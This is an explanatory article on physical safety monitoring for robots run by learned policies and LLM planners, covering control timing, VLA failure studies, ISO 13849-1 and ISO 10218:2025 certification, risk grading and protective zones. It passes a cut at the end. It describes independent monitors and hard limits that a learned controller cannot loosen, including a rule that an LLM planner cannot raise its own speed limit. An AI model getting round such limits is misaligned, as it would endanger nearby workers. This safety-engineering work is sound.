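# Physical safety monitoring for robots driven by learned or LLM-based controllers

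## Robots driven by learned controllers, and where their motion can be limited

A conventional factory robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. A safety engineer can read the program, work out where the arm could reach a person, and put a fence there. In a growing number of robots, a trained neural network chooses the motions, and often a language model chooses the tasks. John Keilman's Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, uses the industry's terms for the two kinds of robot, "deterministic" and "probabilistic". For the newer robots, physical safety monitoring means the sensors, limits and supervising programs that keep them from injuring people even though nobody can list their movements beforehand.

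A learned controller is any part of a robot's control system whose behaviour comes from training. A policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings into motion commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. An LLM planner is a language model that decides which tasks or skills the robot carries out, and in what order.

An illustrative example is an arm at a packing bench beside an aisle where people walk. An LLM planner issues instructions such as "put the tape in the box", and a learned policy moves the arm. The tool can travel at up to 1.5 m/s. The moving parts weigh 20 kg, and the gripper can carry another 3 kg. A laser scanner mounted near the floor detects legs. When someone steps into the scanned area, the arm begins to slow after 0.15 s, which is the total reaction time of the scanner, electronics and drives.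 From full speed, it takes another 0.35 s to stop. These figures don't describe a particular product, but the total of 0.5 s is a useful reference for the timing of everything else in the robot.

### From instruction to motor current

The LLM planner sits at the top of the control chain and is by far the slowest part. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) gives decision times of several seconds to tens of seconds for a large general-purpose model in this role, and about one second for a smaller model trained for the job. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 s per call in one test where it issued the robot's actions itself. The paper also cites a simulated city-navigation test in which the world keeps moving while the model deliberates. Models with longer delays collided more often. At the packing bench, a passer-by could arrive and leave while the planner is making a single decision.

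The next layer is the policy, which runs at about 5 Hz to 200 Hz in published systems. Figure's *Helix* describes the 200 Hz case, a policy that controls a humanoid robot's upper body. A slower vision-language model sits above that policy and runs at 7–9 Hz. It passes down a vector of numbers instead of a sentence, so there is no written plan to check.

A policy's quoted rate can overstate how often it responds to new images. Many policies produce a batch of future actions, called an action chunk, each time the network runs, and the robot carries out some or all of the batch before the network processes another image. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robot controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, takes a new action every 50 ms, but the network runs only every 400 ms. The industrial arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) also finishes every chunk before it queries the model again. Real hardware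 can also run slower than specified. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), ten actions should take 333 ms at the intended 30 Hz, but bench measurements gave 18.5–19.9 Hz, so the same ten actions take about half a second. At full speed, the packing arm would move 60 cm in 400 ms, guided only by images taken before the person stepped in.

The joint controller follows the policy's targets, typically at 50 Hz to 1 kHz. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe a complete chain on one wheeled humanoid: a vision-language model picks subtasks, a policy predicts where hands and head should go, a whole-body controller turns those targets into joint references at 200 Hz, and a further control law computes the torque for each joint of the torso, head and arms:

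$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{\star} - q) + k_d\,(\dot q^{\star} - \dot q) + \tau_g + \tau_{\mathrm{ff}}$$

Here $q$ is the measured joint angle and $q^{\star}$ the commanded one, $\dot q$ and $\dot q^{\star}$ are their speeds, $k_p$ and $k_d$ set stiffness and damping, $\tau_g$ cancels gravity, and $\tau_{\mathrm{ff}}$ is any extra torque the controller adds. The equation has no term for people. If someone's forearm blocks the robot arm while the target moves on, the gap $q^{\star} - q$ grows and the arm pushes harder until it reaches its torque limit, if there is one.

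Motor drives, the electronics that turn a torque command into current, run the fastest loops. The current loop runs at 16 kHz in *AthenaZero* (2026) and at 15 kHz in *Tripody* (2026), where the speed loop runs at 5 kHz. The last column of the table below shows how far the packing arm moves at full speed during each typical interval.

| Layer | Output | Time per output | Tool travel at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
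| LLM planner | next task or skill | 1 s to tens of seconds | 1.5 m or more |
| Policy | motion targets | 5–200 ms | 7.5 mm to 30 cm |
| Joint controller | joint torques or positions | 1–20 ms | 1.5 mm to 3 cm |
| Motor drive | motor current | about 0.06 ms | about 0.1 mm |

Learned control can extend to the lower levels in this table. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a neural network that runs at 1 kHz, handles balance and joint coordination, and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. If a safeguard relies on a conventional joint controller beneath the policy, someone needs to confirm that the robot has one.

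### Why the learned parts are hard to predict

Given enough time, an engineer can check 109,504 lines of code against a written specification. The network that replaced that code has ten million parameters, and no document states what it should do for every combination of joint angles and forces. The behaviour of a VLA with camera input is even harder to specify because its inputs are images. Training data doesn't fill the gap either. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so the cases that matter most for injury are the least represented in training.

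These models perform much worse in unfamiliar scenes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 simulated tasks, first undisturbed and then with one disturbance at a time. The models' success rates were 79% to 97% undisturbed, but averaged only 40% to 63% across 22 disturbances. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success to about a third of the undisturbed rate. Even at its mildest, distracting text in the instruction cut two models' success almost to zero, while the other five kept at least 60% of their normal success. Those two models' undisturbed scores (92.5% and 95%) did not predict this failure.

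The benchmark counts failed tasks, and a failed task may be harmless, such as when the gripper closes on air, so these numbers don't measure danger. They do show that a good record in familiar conditions reveals little about how a policy will perform in new ones. The same holds on real hardware. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a baseline policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand when the camera was in a position absent from its training. A better training method raised that to 14.

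Some wrong actions also look normal. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 193 failed runs of one VLA on simulated household tasks and estimated that 43% of its failures were decision errors, in which the robot chose the wrong target (24%) or lost track of which steps remained (19%). When asked to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber, the robot picked up a knife and left the peeler in the drawer. A monitor that checked only speed and force would not have detected the mistake. Policies may also continue a planned sequence after a failed grasp, as *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) documents. A separate planner adds its own errors. The failure analysis in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes wrong instructions to the VLA and wrong judgements about whether a subtask is finished.

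*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), whose author founded the company STATE16, calls the general pattern a silent failure, in which the system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world and no software crashes. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot told to drive to a pallet. The instruction passes a check on its wording because it is harmless. The low-level controller accepts the speed because it assumes the map is correct. But the map is out of date and there is an obstacle in the aisle, so the robot drives into it even though each check did its job.

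### Hazards, safe states and three kinds of safety

Machinery safety had standard terms before learned controllers existed. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as 20 kg of moving arm or a box cutter in the gripper. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same arm carries more risk beside a busy aisle than in an empty room. A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm at the packing bench when the scanner detects legs. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a to e. A zone is a region of space with a rule attached, such as "slow down" or "never enter".

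The safe state is the condition a safeguard puts the robot in when the safeguard is triggered. For the packing arm, that is a standstill with the brakes on. The right state depends on the machine. The robot built by Tao and colleagues has a vertical lift driven by a lead screw that holds its position without power, so a power cut leaves the load where it is. But Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in the Mint report that a two-legged robot "can fall over and crush you".

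An actuation limit is an upper bound on joint position, speed, force or torque that the controller cannot exceed. The whole-body controller in *Pixel* uses repulsion terms to steer joints away from the ends of their range. Tao and colleagues describe these terms as soft preferences, which the controller blends with its other objectives. They are therefore not actuation limits, because a strong enough pull towards a hand target could outweigh them.

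These terms grew up around physical injury from a moving machine. Kim and colleagues argue that robots with large pretrained models need a wider notion, and they distinguish action safety, decision safety and human-centered safety:

- Action safety concerns physical execution: avoiding collisions, respecting joint limits, keeping contact forces safe. The packing arm violates it by striking a passer-by.
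- Decision safety concerns whether the behaviour makes sense in context. Their example is a soft toy placed on a hot stove; at the bench, it might be a box cutter left open among the padding for the next worker to find.
- Human-centered safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time. An arm that lunges towards the aisle and always halts in time has hit nobody, but the staff may come to dread the aisle.

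The three can conflict. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead have the robot slow down, keep a wider distance (for example, 1.0 m rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision), and set the pan down farther away. The example has not been tested experimentally, but it shows why stopping isn't automatically safe.

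### Five places to put a limit

The highest level at which a robot's motion can be limited is the plan. A checker can read the planner's output before anything moves and refuse an instruction that breaks a rule. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RoboGuard, which tests language-model plans against rules specific to the context. A check at this level can identify an object as a knife, but it cannot detect a person who steps up to the bench two seconds after the check has run.

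One level below the policy, software can act on the policy's commands. CORE, from the same list, derives safety regions from camera images and uses them to filter the controller's commands. A program that replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one is called a safety filter. The arm driver in *Biconvex Optimization for Smooth Minimum-Time Trajectories around Convex Obstacles* (2026) uses a simpler measure, setting the commanded speed to zero if the command stream stalls for 10 ms, and a rate limiter caps joint speed and acceleration. Both are ordinary control software, and the stall check does not catch bad commands that arrive on time.

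A safety controller is a separate computer that runs the certified safety functions, meaning those that an independent body has assessed against a functional-safety standard. It reads the scanner and the stop button directly and can override the robot's main computer. At the packing bench, it does not track the tape or boxes. It stops the arm whenever the scanner detects legs in the zone, whether or not the arm was about to do anything dangerous. This rule loses packing time, but it keeps the function simple enough to assess.

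The drive can enforce its own speed and torque limits at the motor. It responds faster than the other electronics but has no information about where people are standing.

The last place to limit motion is in the robot's mechanics and surroundings, where limits such as smaller motors, a lighter arm or a fence work even with every computer switched off. According to Mint, Agility's humanoids in an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, and Cobot builds wheeled robots that move at walking pace and lack a crushing grip. Each of these measures gives up shared space, speed or strength.

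### Assuming the worst of the policy

Nobody can list everything a learned policy will do, so the safety design assumes that it may command anything the hardware can carry out, at any moment. For the packing arm, this means the arm could move towards the aisle at 1.5 m/s with 3 kg in the gripper, even after a month of faultless packing and regardless of the planner's instructions. The last limit protecting people must therefore not depend on the policy, the planner, or the computer that runs them.

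*AI Agent Systems* (2026) holds that limits on collision, force and workspace must apply "regardless of language intent". *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* places hard limits on force and speed below the planner, along with a stop that works even if the planning model fails. Kim and colleagues go further and want the guarding layer to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards. They concede that this is difficult when the guard is itself a large pretrained model, because models from different makers may have learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes. The same problem could affect the Grid Robotics design, where the monitor that triggers an immediate stop may be a small vision-language model, so such a monitor could be a good early safeguard but is a poor candidate for the last one.

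The industry, however, isn't building safety controllers that are completely isolated from the learned policy. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Mint report's author that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. The worst-case assumption allows this, provided that messages from the learned side can only tighten a limit. If the policy's computer could raise the speed limit by reporting that the aisle is clear, the last limit would depend on the policy.

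This cautious assumption is warranted even for a policy with a long clean record, because the record is evidence only about the scenes the policy has met, and a knocked camera is enough to create a new one. The assumption also makes the engineering easier. Engineers cannot usefully predict what the network will do next, but they can measure the arm's top speed, mass, reach and stopping time, which together set an upper limit on how hard the arm can hit.

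Limiting a robot's motion gives little protection against harm from what it is holding, because a blade moving at a tenth of full speed still cuts. Protection has to come from checks on the plan and the command, which rest on much weaker assurances than motion limits do, or from keeping blades away from the bench.

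## Deciding which limits must be certified

The packing arm could have dozens of limits, such as a cap on tool speed, a stop for the aisle, a ban on picking up blades, and a check on each instruction from the planner. Certifying all of them is impractical. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), Markus Winter, a safety product manager at the automation company KEBA, warns that development times of several years are not unusual when certification by an accredited body is included. Some of the limits can't be certified at all, because no assessable sensor can detect what they forbid. Choosing which limits to certify starts with understanding what certification establishes.

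### What a certificate attests

ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls and grades them by performance level (PL). IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry and grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d. A manufacturer of scanners or safety controllers often develops the product under IEC 61508, and a machine builder then combines such products under ISO 13849-1.

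Each performance level sets a range for the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below converts that range into years of continuous running.

| PL | PFH | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
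| e | below 10⁻⁷ | over 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. Someone is hurt only if a person then enters the arm's path before anyone notices the fault. Such failures are rare on one machine but add up across a fleet. A thousand packing benches, each running 6,000 hours a year with a stop function that only just meets PL d, would together have about six a year.

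Engineers calculate the PFH from component data, and self-diagnosis makes a large difference to the result. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a reprint of an article that a member of the robot-standard committee wrote for the chip maker Analog Devices, gives a useful case: a single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years. Its raw failure rate is

$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{62 \times 8760\ \text{h}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour},$$

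which is only PL c. Suppose self-tests catch 90% of the dangerous faults and stop the arm each time. The remaining 10% amount to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within PL d. The value in ISO 13849-1's own table for this arrangement is higher, 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, mainly because the testing circuit can fail too.

Redundancy is the other way to lower the rate. ISO 13849-1 sorts circuit structures into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without self-tests, and Category 2 adds the tests. In Category 3, no single fault can disable the function, which usually means two channels that check each other. Category 4 also withstands a build-up of undetected faults. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the tests in Category 2 must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the function, or run when the function is triggered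 and still prevent the hazard. If 30 people an hour walk into the scanned area at the packing bench, the first option requires a test at least every 1.2 seconds.

A complete safety function runs from sensor to motor, and the PFH values of its parts add up. With invented but plausible figures for the packing arm's stop:

$$\underbrace{1.0 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{scanner}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{safety controller}} + \underbrace{2.0 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{drives}} = 3.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

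The sum is within PL d. The function also cannot be rated higher than its weakest part, so a PL b drive stop limits it to PL b even with an excellent scanner.

Two channels help only if they fail independently. One lightning strike or one overheated cabinet can disable both, so ISO 13849-1 requires measures against common-cause failures. If both channels run identical software, the same input triggers the same bug in both.

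The PFH covers only random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks or a memory cell that flips. Coding errors and misread specifications are systematic failures, present from the start, and the standards address them through the development process. DGUV's guide describes a functional safety plan, a review of the specification before design begins, and reviews and tests for each phase of software development. A certificate attests that the developers followed this process, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate but much stronger than a good track record in a demonstration.

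Certification also requires the safety software to be independent of the other software. IEC 61508 treats all software on a shared computer as safety-related unless the developer can show that a failure in the non-safety software cannot disturb the safety software. Nobody can bring a large neural network and its operating system up to the standard for safety-related software, so the practical solution is to run the safety functions on a separate controller.

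### What a certificate leaves open

A safety function is certified against its specification, which, according to DGUV, must include the triggering event, the required reaction, the performance level (PL), the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for restarting. For the packing arm, one entry might read: "When the scanner detects an object in the zone, all joints must stop within 0.5 s, at PL d. If power fails, the brakes must hold the arm. The arm may restart only after a worker presses reset."

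An assessor can check that the stop does this. The certificate doesn't cover whether the bench needs a second scanner on the far side or whether anyone considered the box cutter. The review of the specification catches vague or contradictory entries, but not hazards that nobody listed. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the part of the robot standard for complete installations, robot applications vary too much for a full list of significant hazards. The builder of each installation therefore has to list that installation's hazards.

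The certificate also doesn't cover whether the task makes sense. If the planner commands the arm to pack an aerosol can next to a heating pad, the speed limit and the aisle stop will both work correctly but won't prevent it.

### A software safety monitor compared

A software safety monitor can detect some hazards that the certified functions can't. It can identify the aerosol can in a camera image, or reject the instruction before the arm moves. The comparison below shows what an engineer gives up by relying on it.

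| | Certified safety function | Software safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Calculated hardware failure rate, documented development, independent assessment | Test results and operating record |
| Failure rate | Bounded, at most 10⁻⁶ per hour for PL d | Unknown, or a miss rate on a test set |
| Computer and sensors | Own controller and own inputs | Often the policy's computer, cameras and encoders |
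| When it crashes | Self-tests detect the fault and the robot goes to its safe state | Depends on the surrounding code; the last command may stay in force |
| What it can judge | A few measurable quantities, such as speed or an object in a zone | Objects, instructions and context |

A low miss rate on a test set can make a monitor look safer than it is. Suppose a policy issues an unsafe command once every 100 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them. One unsafe command gets through every 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 100 times the upper PFH limit for PL d, although the two quantities aren't quite the same, because an unsafe command harms nobody if the bench is empty.

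More testing can't realistically close that gap. If failures occur at random with a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that $\lambda$ is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a developer needs

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{3.0}{10^{-6}} = 3\ \text{million hours}$$

without a single failure. Twenty benches running day and night would take 17 years. The count also starts again after every software update, and it holds only for scenes like those in the test. Certified functions escape this arithmetic because their hardware rate comes from component data and their software is small enough to review.

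A software monitor still reduces risk. If it blocks 99% of unsafe commands, the certified stop acts less often and the arm packs more boxes. But the engineer can't count on that 99% when deciding how reliable the certified stop has to be.

### One speed limit, built twice

Suppose the packing arm's tool must stay at or below 250 mm/s while a worker refills the carton stack. An engineer could build this limit either way, which makes the difference easier to follow.

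The first version of the speed limit is a clamp, a few lines of code in the same process as the policy. It calculates the tool speed each command would produce and scales the command down if that speed is above 250 mm/s. The second version runs on the safety controller, which reads the joint positions through two separate channels, calculates the actual tool speed, and stops the arm if that speed exceeds the limit.

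The first case is a software hang. The policy's process freezes just as the worker presses the refill button, while the tool is moving at 1.5 m/s. The clamp freezes too. If the joint controller keeps following the last velocity command, the arm continues at six times the permitted speed until something else stops it. A stall check in another process would help, but not if the whole computer crashed. The safety controller is unaffected, so it measures 1.5 m/s and stops the arm. If the safety controller itself hangs, a watchdog (a timer circuit that the program must keep resetting) runs out and disables the drives.

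The next case is a wrong sensor value, where one joint encoder develops a fault and reports half the true speed. The clamp passes a command for 250 mm/s, the joint controller speeds up until the encoder reports that value, and the tool moves at 500 mm/s. No alarm sounds, because the main computer's values are all consistent. The safety controller detects a mismatch between its two channels and stops the arm. A single-channel Category 2 design would depend on its self-tests to catch the fault.

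One version of this error defeats both channels. Someone fits a gripper 20 cm longer than the old one and forgets to update the tool length in the settings. If the old gripper's tip was 80 cm from the turning joint, the new tip moves at 312 mm/s when the calculated speed is 250 mm/s. The two channels agree because they use the same wrong length. Only a commissioning test with an external speed measurement protects against this, whatever the performance level.

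The third case is a bad update. A new release of the policy outputs speeds in metres per second, but the clamp still compares them with 250, its limit in millimetres per second. Every command now passes, even one for 1.5 metres per second, and no error message appears. The release didn't change the safety controller's software, so the controller still enforces the limit. It stops the arm repeatedly, and the staff find the mistake within the hour.

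A certified safety function can also have wrong settings. If a technician types 2500 mm/s instead of 250, the function enforces a limit of 2.5 m/s. ISO 13849-1 requires that only authorised persons change safety parameters and that they document each change. Deliberate tampering is a security problem and needs separate protection.

The sensible design uses both versions, with the clamp set slightly lower, say at 230 mm/s. The clamp then keeps the motion smooth, and the certified function rarely has to act. A bench that halts twenty times a day loses output and gives staff a strong motivation to defeat the safety function. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any such motivation.

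### From a list of hazards to a required level

The engineer first lists everything at the bench that could hurt someone, then rates each hazard as if no protective device existed. ISO 13849-1 has a risk graph for this in an annex, with three two-way choices: whether the injury could be serious, meaning irreversible or fatal, or only slight; whether people are exposed often or for long, or only seldom and briefly; and whether they could avoid the harm once it begins, or hardly at all.

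Each of the graph's eight outcomes can be found by counting up from PL a. The required performance level rises by two levels if the injury could be serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one if people could hardly avoid the harm. A 20 kg arm that swings into the aisle at 1.5 m/s requires PL e because it could fracture a skull, people walk past all day, and nobody can step aside in half a second.

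The annex also lets an engineer go down one level if there is good reason to consider the hazardous event improbable. With a programmed arm, the engineer might argue that the path never points towards the aisle, but that argument is unavailable for a learned policy because it has no fixed path.

The robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, sets its own default level for the same stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, reproduces part of the table that gives each safety function a default level. The protective stop, which is triggered by a protective device such as the scanner, has a default of PL d, as does the reduced-speed limit of at most 250 mm/s. The emergency stop (the red button) needs only PL c. A designer who wants a different level must carry out and document a more extensive risk assessment. IBF describes the annex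 with this table as informative, but IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), from a maker of industrial safety switches, lists it as normative, or binding. Anyone planning to depart from a default would need to check the annex's status in the standard itself.

A standard for one type of machine takes precedence over a general one, so the designer of the packing bench may use PL d. The graph's PL e result still shows that the bench relies heavily on electronics, and a waist-high barrier along part of the aisle might be the better investment. The barrier would leave fewer people in reach, which would change exposure from frequent to seldom, and the graph would then give PL d as well.

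The table below applies the method to the packing bench. The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Hazard | Severity, exposure, avoidability | Level from graph | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a passer-by | Serious, frequent, hardly avoidable | e (default in robot standard: d) | Certified stop, triggered by the scanner |
| Arm moves fast while a worker refills cartons | Serious, seldom, hardly avoidable | d | Certified speed limit |
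| Arm restarts while a worker clears a jam | Serious, seldom, hardly avoidable | d | Certified restart interlock with manual reset |
| Gripper traps a hand against the bench | Serious, seldom, hardly avoidable | d | Certified limits on force and speed |
| Gripper drops a 3 kg item on a foot | Slight, frequent, hardly avoidable | c | Certified load-holding function in the gripper |
| Arm hands a worker a knife blade first | Serious, seldom, hardly avoidable | d | No standard function; keep loose blades away, hand over items only through a tray, check the plan |
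| Arm leaves an open cutter in the padding of a box | Serious, seldom, hardly avoidable | d | No standard function; fixed cutter holder with a switch, check the plan |
| Arm stacks a box that later falls into the aisle | Slight, frequent, hardly avoidable | c | No standard function; raised shelf edge, check the stack by camera |

The last three hazards score as high as those above them, but no standard safety function covers them because their triggering events are hard to detect with certified equipment. A certified scanner can detect an object in a zone, but detecting that a blade points at somebody's hand requires recognising the blade, its direction and the hand, which in practice takes a trained model working from camera images. Standards for trained models in safety functions exist only in outline so far. The falling box poses a further difficulty because the harm may come an hour after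 the arm has stopped.

A checker on the planner's output will catch some of these cases, but its failure rate is unknown, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard against a serious injury. It is better to change the bench so that the hazard disappears or a simple sensor can detect it. A tray between the arm and the worker removes the direct handover. A switch in the cutter holder can prevent the bench from releasing any box until the cutter is back in place. Checking whether the robot left something dangerous behind then relies on a single electrical contact, which an engineer can build to PL d. The switch works only for that cutter, so the bench must have no others.

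Where no such conversion is possible, the table entry should be "software check only", and the builder has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That risk is usually unacceptable when a loose knife is next to people.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

In February 2025, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the installation an integrator builds around it.

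Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who led the working group, reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. These include the protective stop, monitoring of speed limits, monitored standstill (a check that a stopped arm stays still), the restart interlock, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. She writes that every manufacturer has gaps to fill. The added requirements are the most useful change for robots with learned controllers, because a builder can buy these limits with the robot instead of developing them.

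Part 1 now also divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), an analysis from Italy's workplace insurance institute INAIL, lists the conditions for Class I: the arm's moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool can reach at most 250 mm/s, and it can exert at most 50 N. All other robots are Class II. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b, which a single channel without self-tests can achieve.

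These thresholds apply to what the hardware can do before any safety function limits it. The packing arm weighs 20 kg and can reach 1.5 m/s, so a certified cap of 250 mm/s would not make it a Class I robot. This worst-case view suits a learned policy, but it doesn't account for what the arm holds. The force test spreads the 50 N over a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², and a blade's edge has a far smaller area. A Class I robot holding a box cutter can therefore injure someone badly while its own stop function is only PL b. As Ferraro and colleagues point out, the integrator of a high-risk application then has to provide safety functions at a higher level, for instance by adding an external one.

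The revision relaxed the redundancy requirement for Class II robots. The 2011 edition required PL d with a Category 3 structure. The new edition also allows PL d without Category 3 if the PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, the table value for the self-testing single channel in the earlier calculation.

The committee debated this for years, according to ELE Times. The article supports the change on the grounds that systematic failures worry designers of complex electronics more than random ones do, and that modern semiconductors fail less often and test themselves better than older mechanical parts. Its author wrote for a company that sells such semiconductors, but the reasoning is sound, because a second identical channel doesn't protect against a bug that both channels share. The new option is also stricter in one respect. Under the old rule, two channels of mediocre components with 60% fault detection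 could pass with a worse PFH than a good single channel has now. Winter of KEBA asks whether robots will come with single-channel safety in future. For a builder considering one, the fault detection figure deserves the closest look, because a single channel relies entirely on its self-tests to catch a hardware fault before the safety function is lost.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume conformity with the Machinery Directive requirements they cover. The same decision repeals that list from 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive.

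### When the task program is a trained model

The 2025 edition of Part 2 applies to the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program along with the robot and its gripper. The definition is this broad because the same arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO's examples of payloads are a hot metal bolt, which is harmful despite being small, and a large but harmless box of paper tissues.

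With a conventional robot, the task program is a file. An assessor can run it, watch the arm move bolts, and record the hazards. At the packing bench, it isn't obvious what counts as the task program. The policy's weights determine how the arm moves, but with the same weights the robot will pack tissues or fetch a knife, depending on the instruction. The instruction comes from the LLM planner, which writes a new sequence for every order. On the strictest reading, the task program includes that sequence, so the program for a future order doesn't exist yet when the assessor visits.

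One response is to freeze the controller. The builder records the exact weights and the planner's model version, prompt and skill list, and treats any change as a new application that needs a new assessment. This fits the wording of the standard well, but it would be hard to sustain if the developers retrain the policy every week. It also provides less assurance than it seems to, because a frozen network can still behave in new ways when the scene changes.

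The alternative, which is stronger for hazards of motion, is to assess the limits around the program. If certified functions cap speed, force and reach regardless of what the policy commands, the assessor can treat the task program as "any motion within these limits" and rate the hazards for the worst such motion. This part of the assessment still holds after the policy is retrained.

It doesn't work for the last three rows of the hazard table, which depend on what the arm holds and where it leaves things. For those, the builder has to fix the set of objects and tools as part of the intended use, which Nelson Shea also counts as part of the application. Either adding an item to the catalogue or retraining the policy means assessing these rows again. Part 2 also covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. If the robot takes instructions in plain language, the integrator can easily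 foresee a worker saying "pass me the knife".

The software rules of ISO 13849-1 offer little help with the model itself because they apply to safety-related software, which a packing policy isn't. DGUV also reports that the section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. The learned controller is therefore part of the assessed application, but there is no matching set of rules for how to build or test it. The standard's section on changing safety parameters through software is more useful. It covers manual changes by authorised persons and excludes automated ones, so an LLM planner can't use this procedure to raise its own speed limit for an urgent order.

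### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 applies where the public has restricted access or none, and the people near the robot are working adults. This includes warehouses and logistics centres, so the standard covers the packing bench. It would not cover the same bench in a shop where customers and children walk past.

The standard also excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, medical and healthcare robots, robots that lift or carry people, and robots for military, law-enforcement, underwater, airborne or space use. Laboratory automation remains in scope. Many robots that companies now develop with learned controllers are meant for homes and care settings, so the standard does not cover them. Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.

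ISO 10218 excludes some hazards even for robots it covers. If the packing arm stands on a driverless platform, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of driving. It also excludes loads that could be dangerous by their nature, such as molten metal and acids. It is debatable whether an open box cutter counts as such a load, but the builder should assess it either way.

heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that no safety standard yet existed for robots that have to balance, a gap that ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill. Agility nevertheless equipped Digit with a safety controller whose functions correspond to PL d. This is possible because ISO 13849-1 grades the safety function regardless of the type of machine. A buyer can rely on the stop circuit to that degree, but a performance level doesn't show whether stopping is safe for a robot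 that may then fall over.

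## Setting zones and separation distances

A certified stop protects a passer-by only if it starts early enough. The packing arm needs half a second to come to rest, and someone walking towards the bench covers 80 cm in that time. The engineer therefore has to work out where the stop must trigger by drawing zones around the arm and calculating the size of each.

### Zones for the robot and zones for people

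A keep-out volume is a region that the robot may not enter, such as the space above the aisle. The safety controller enforces it by reading the joint angles through two channels, calculating where the tool and elbow are, and stopping the arm at the boundary. Manufacturers call this safe position limitation. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* lists it among the functions for which ISO 10218:2025 sets a separate performance level.

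The boundary of a keep-out volume has to allow for braking. If the controller reacts only when the tool reaches the boundary, a tool moving at 1.5 m/s can overshoot by up to 49 cm. The engineer either sets the boundary that far back or buys a controller that predicts the stopping point and brakes earlier. A keep-out volume doesn't detect people, so it can't protect someone who leans over the bench, but it does shrink the hazard zone, the space in which the moving arm could hit somebody.

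Warning and stop zones change the robot's speed when a person enters them. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement with a horizontal laser scanner that watches a protective field and a warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while both fields are clear. It slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops once the person enters the protective field. The packing bench has a simpler version with a single reduced speed of 0.25 m/s.

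A mobile robot also has an operating area, the part of the building where it may drive. The planner's map usually shows this area, but the software that locates the robot on the map is rarely certified. Walls, gates, or a light curtain across an exit can enforce the boundary. A scanner on the robot will stop it for a person but won't keep it out of an empty corridor.

### Sensors with a certified rating

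Conventional presence sensors measure distance or detect movement or an interrupted beam, without using a trained model. The table lists typical ratings for these products, but a specific product's rating is always the one on its certificate.

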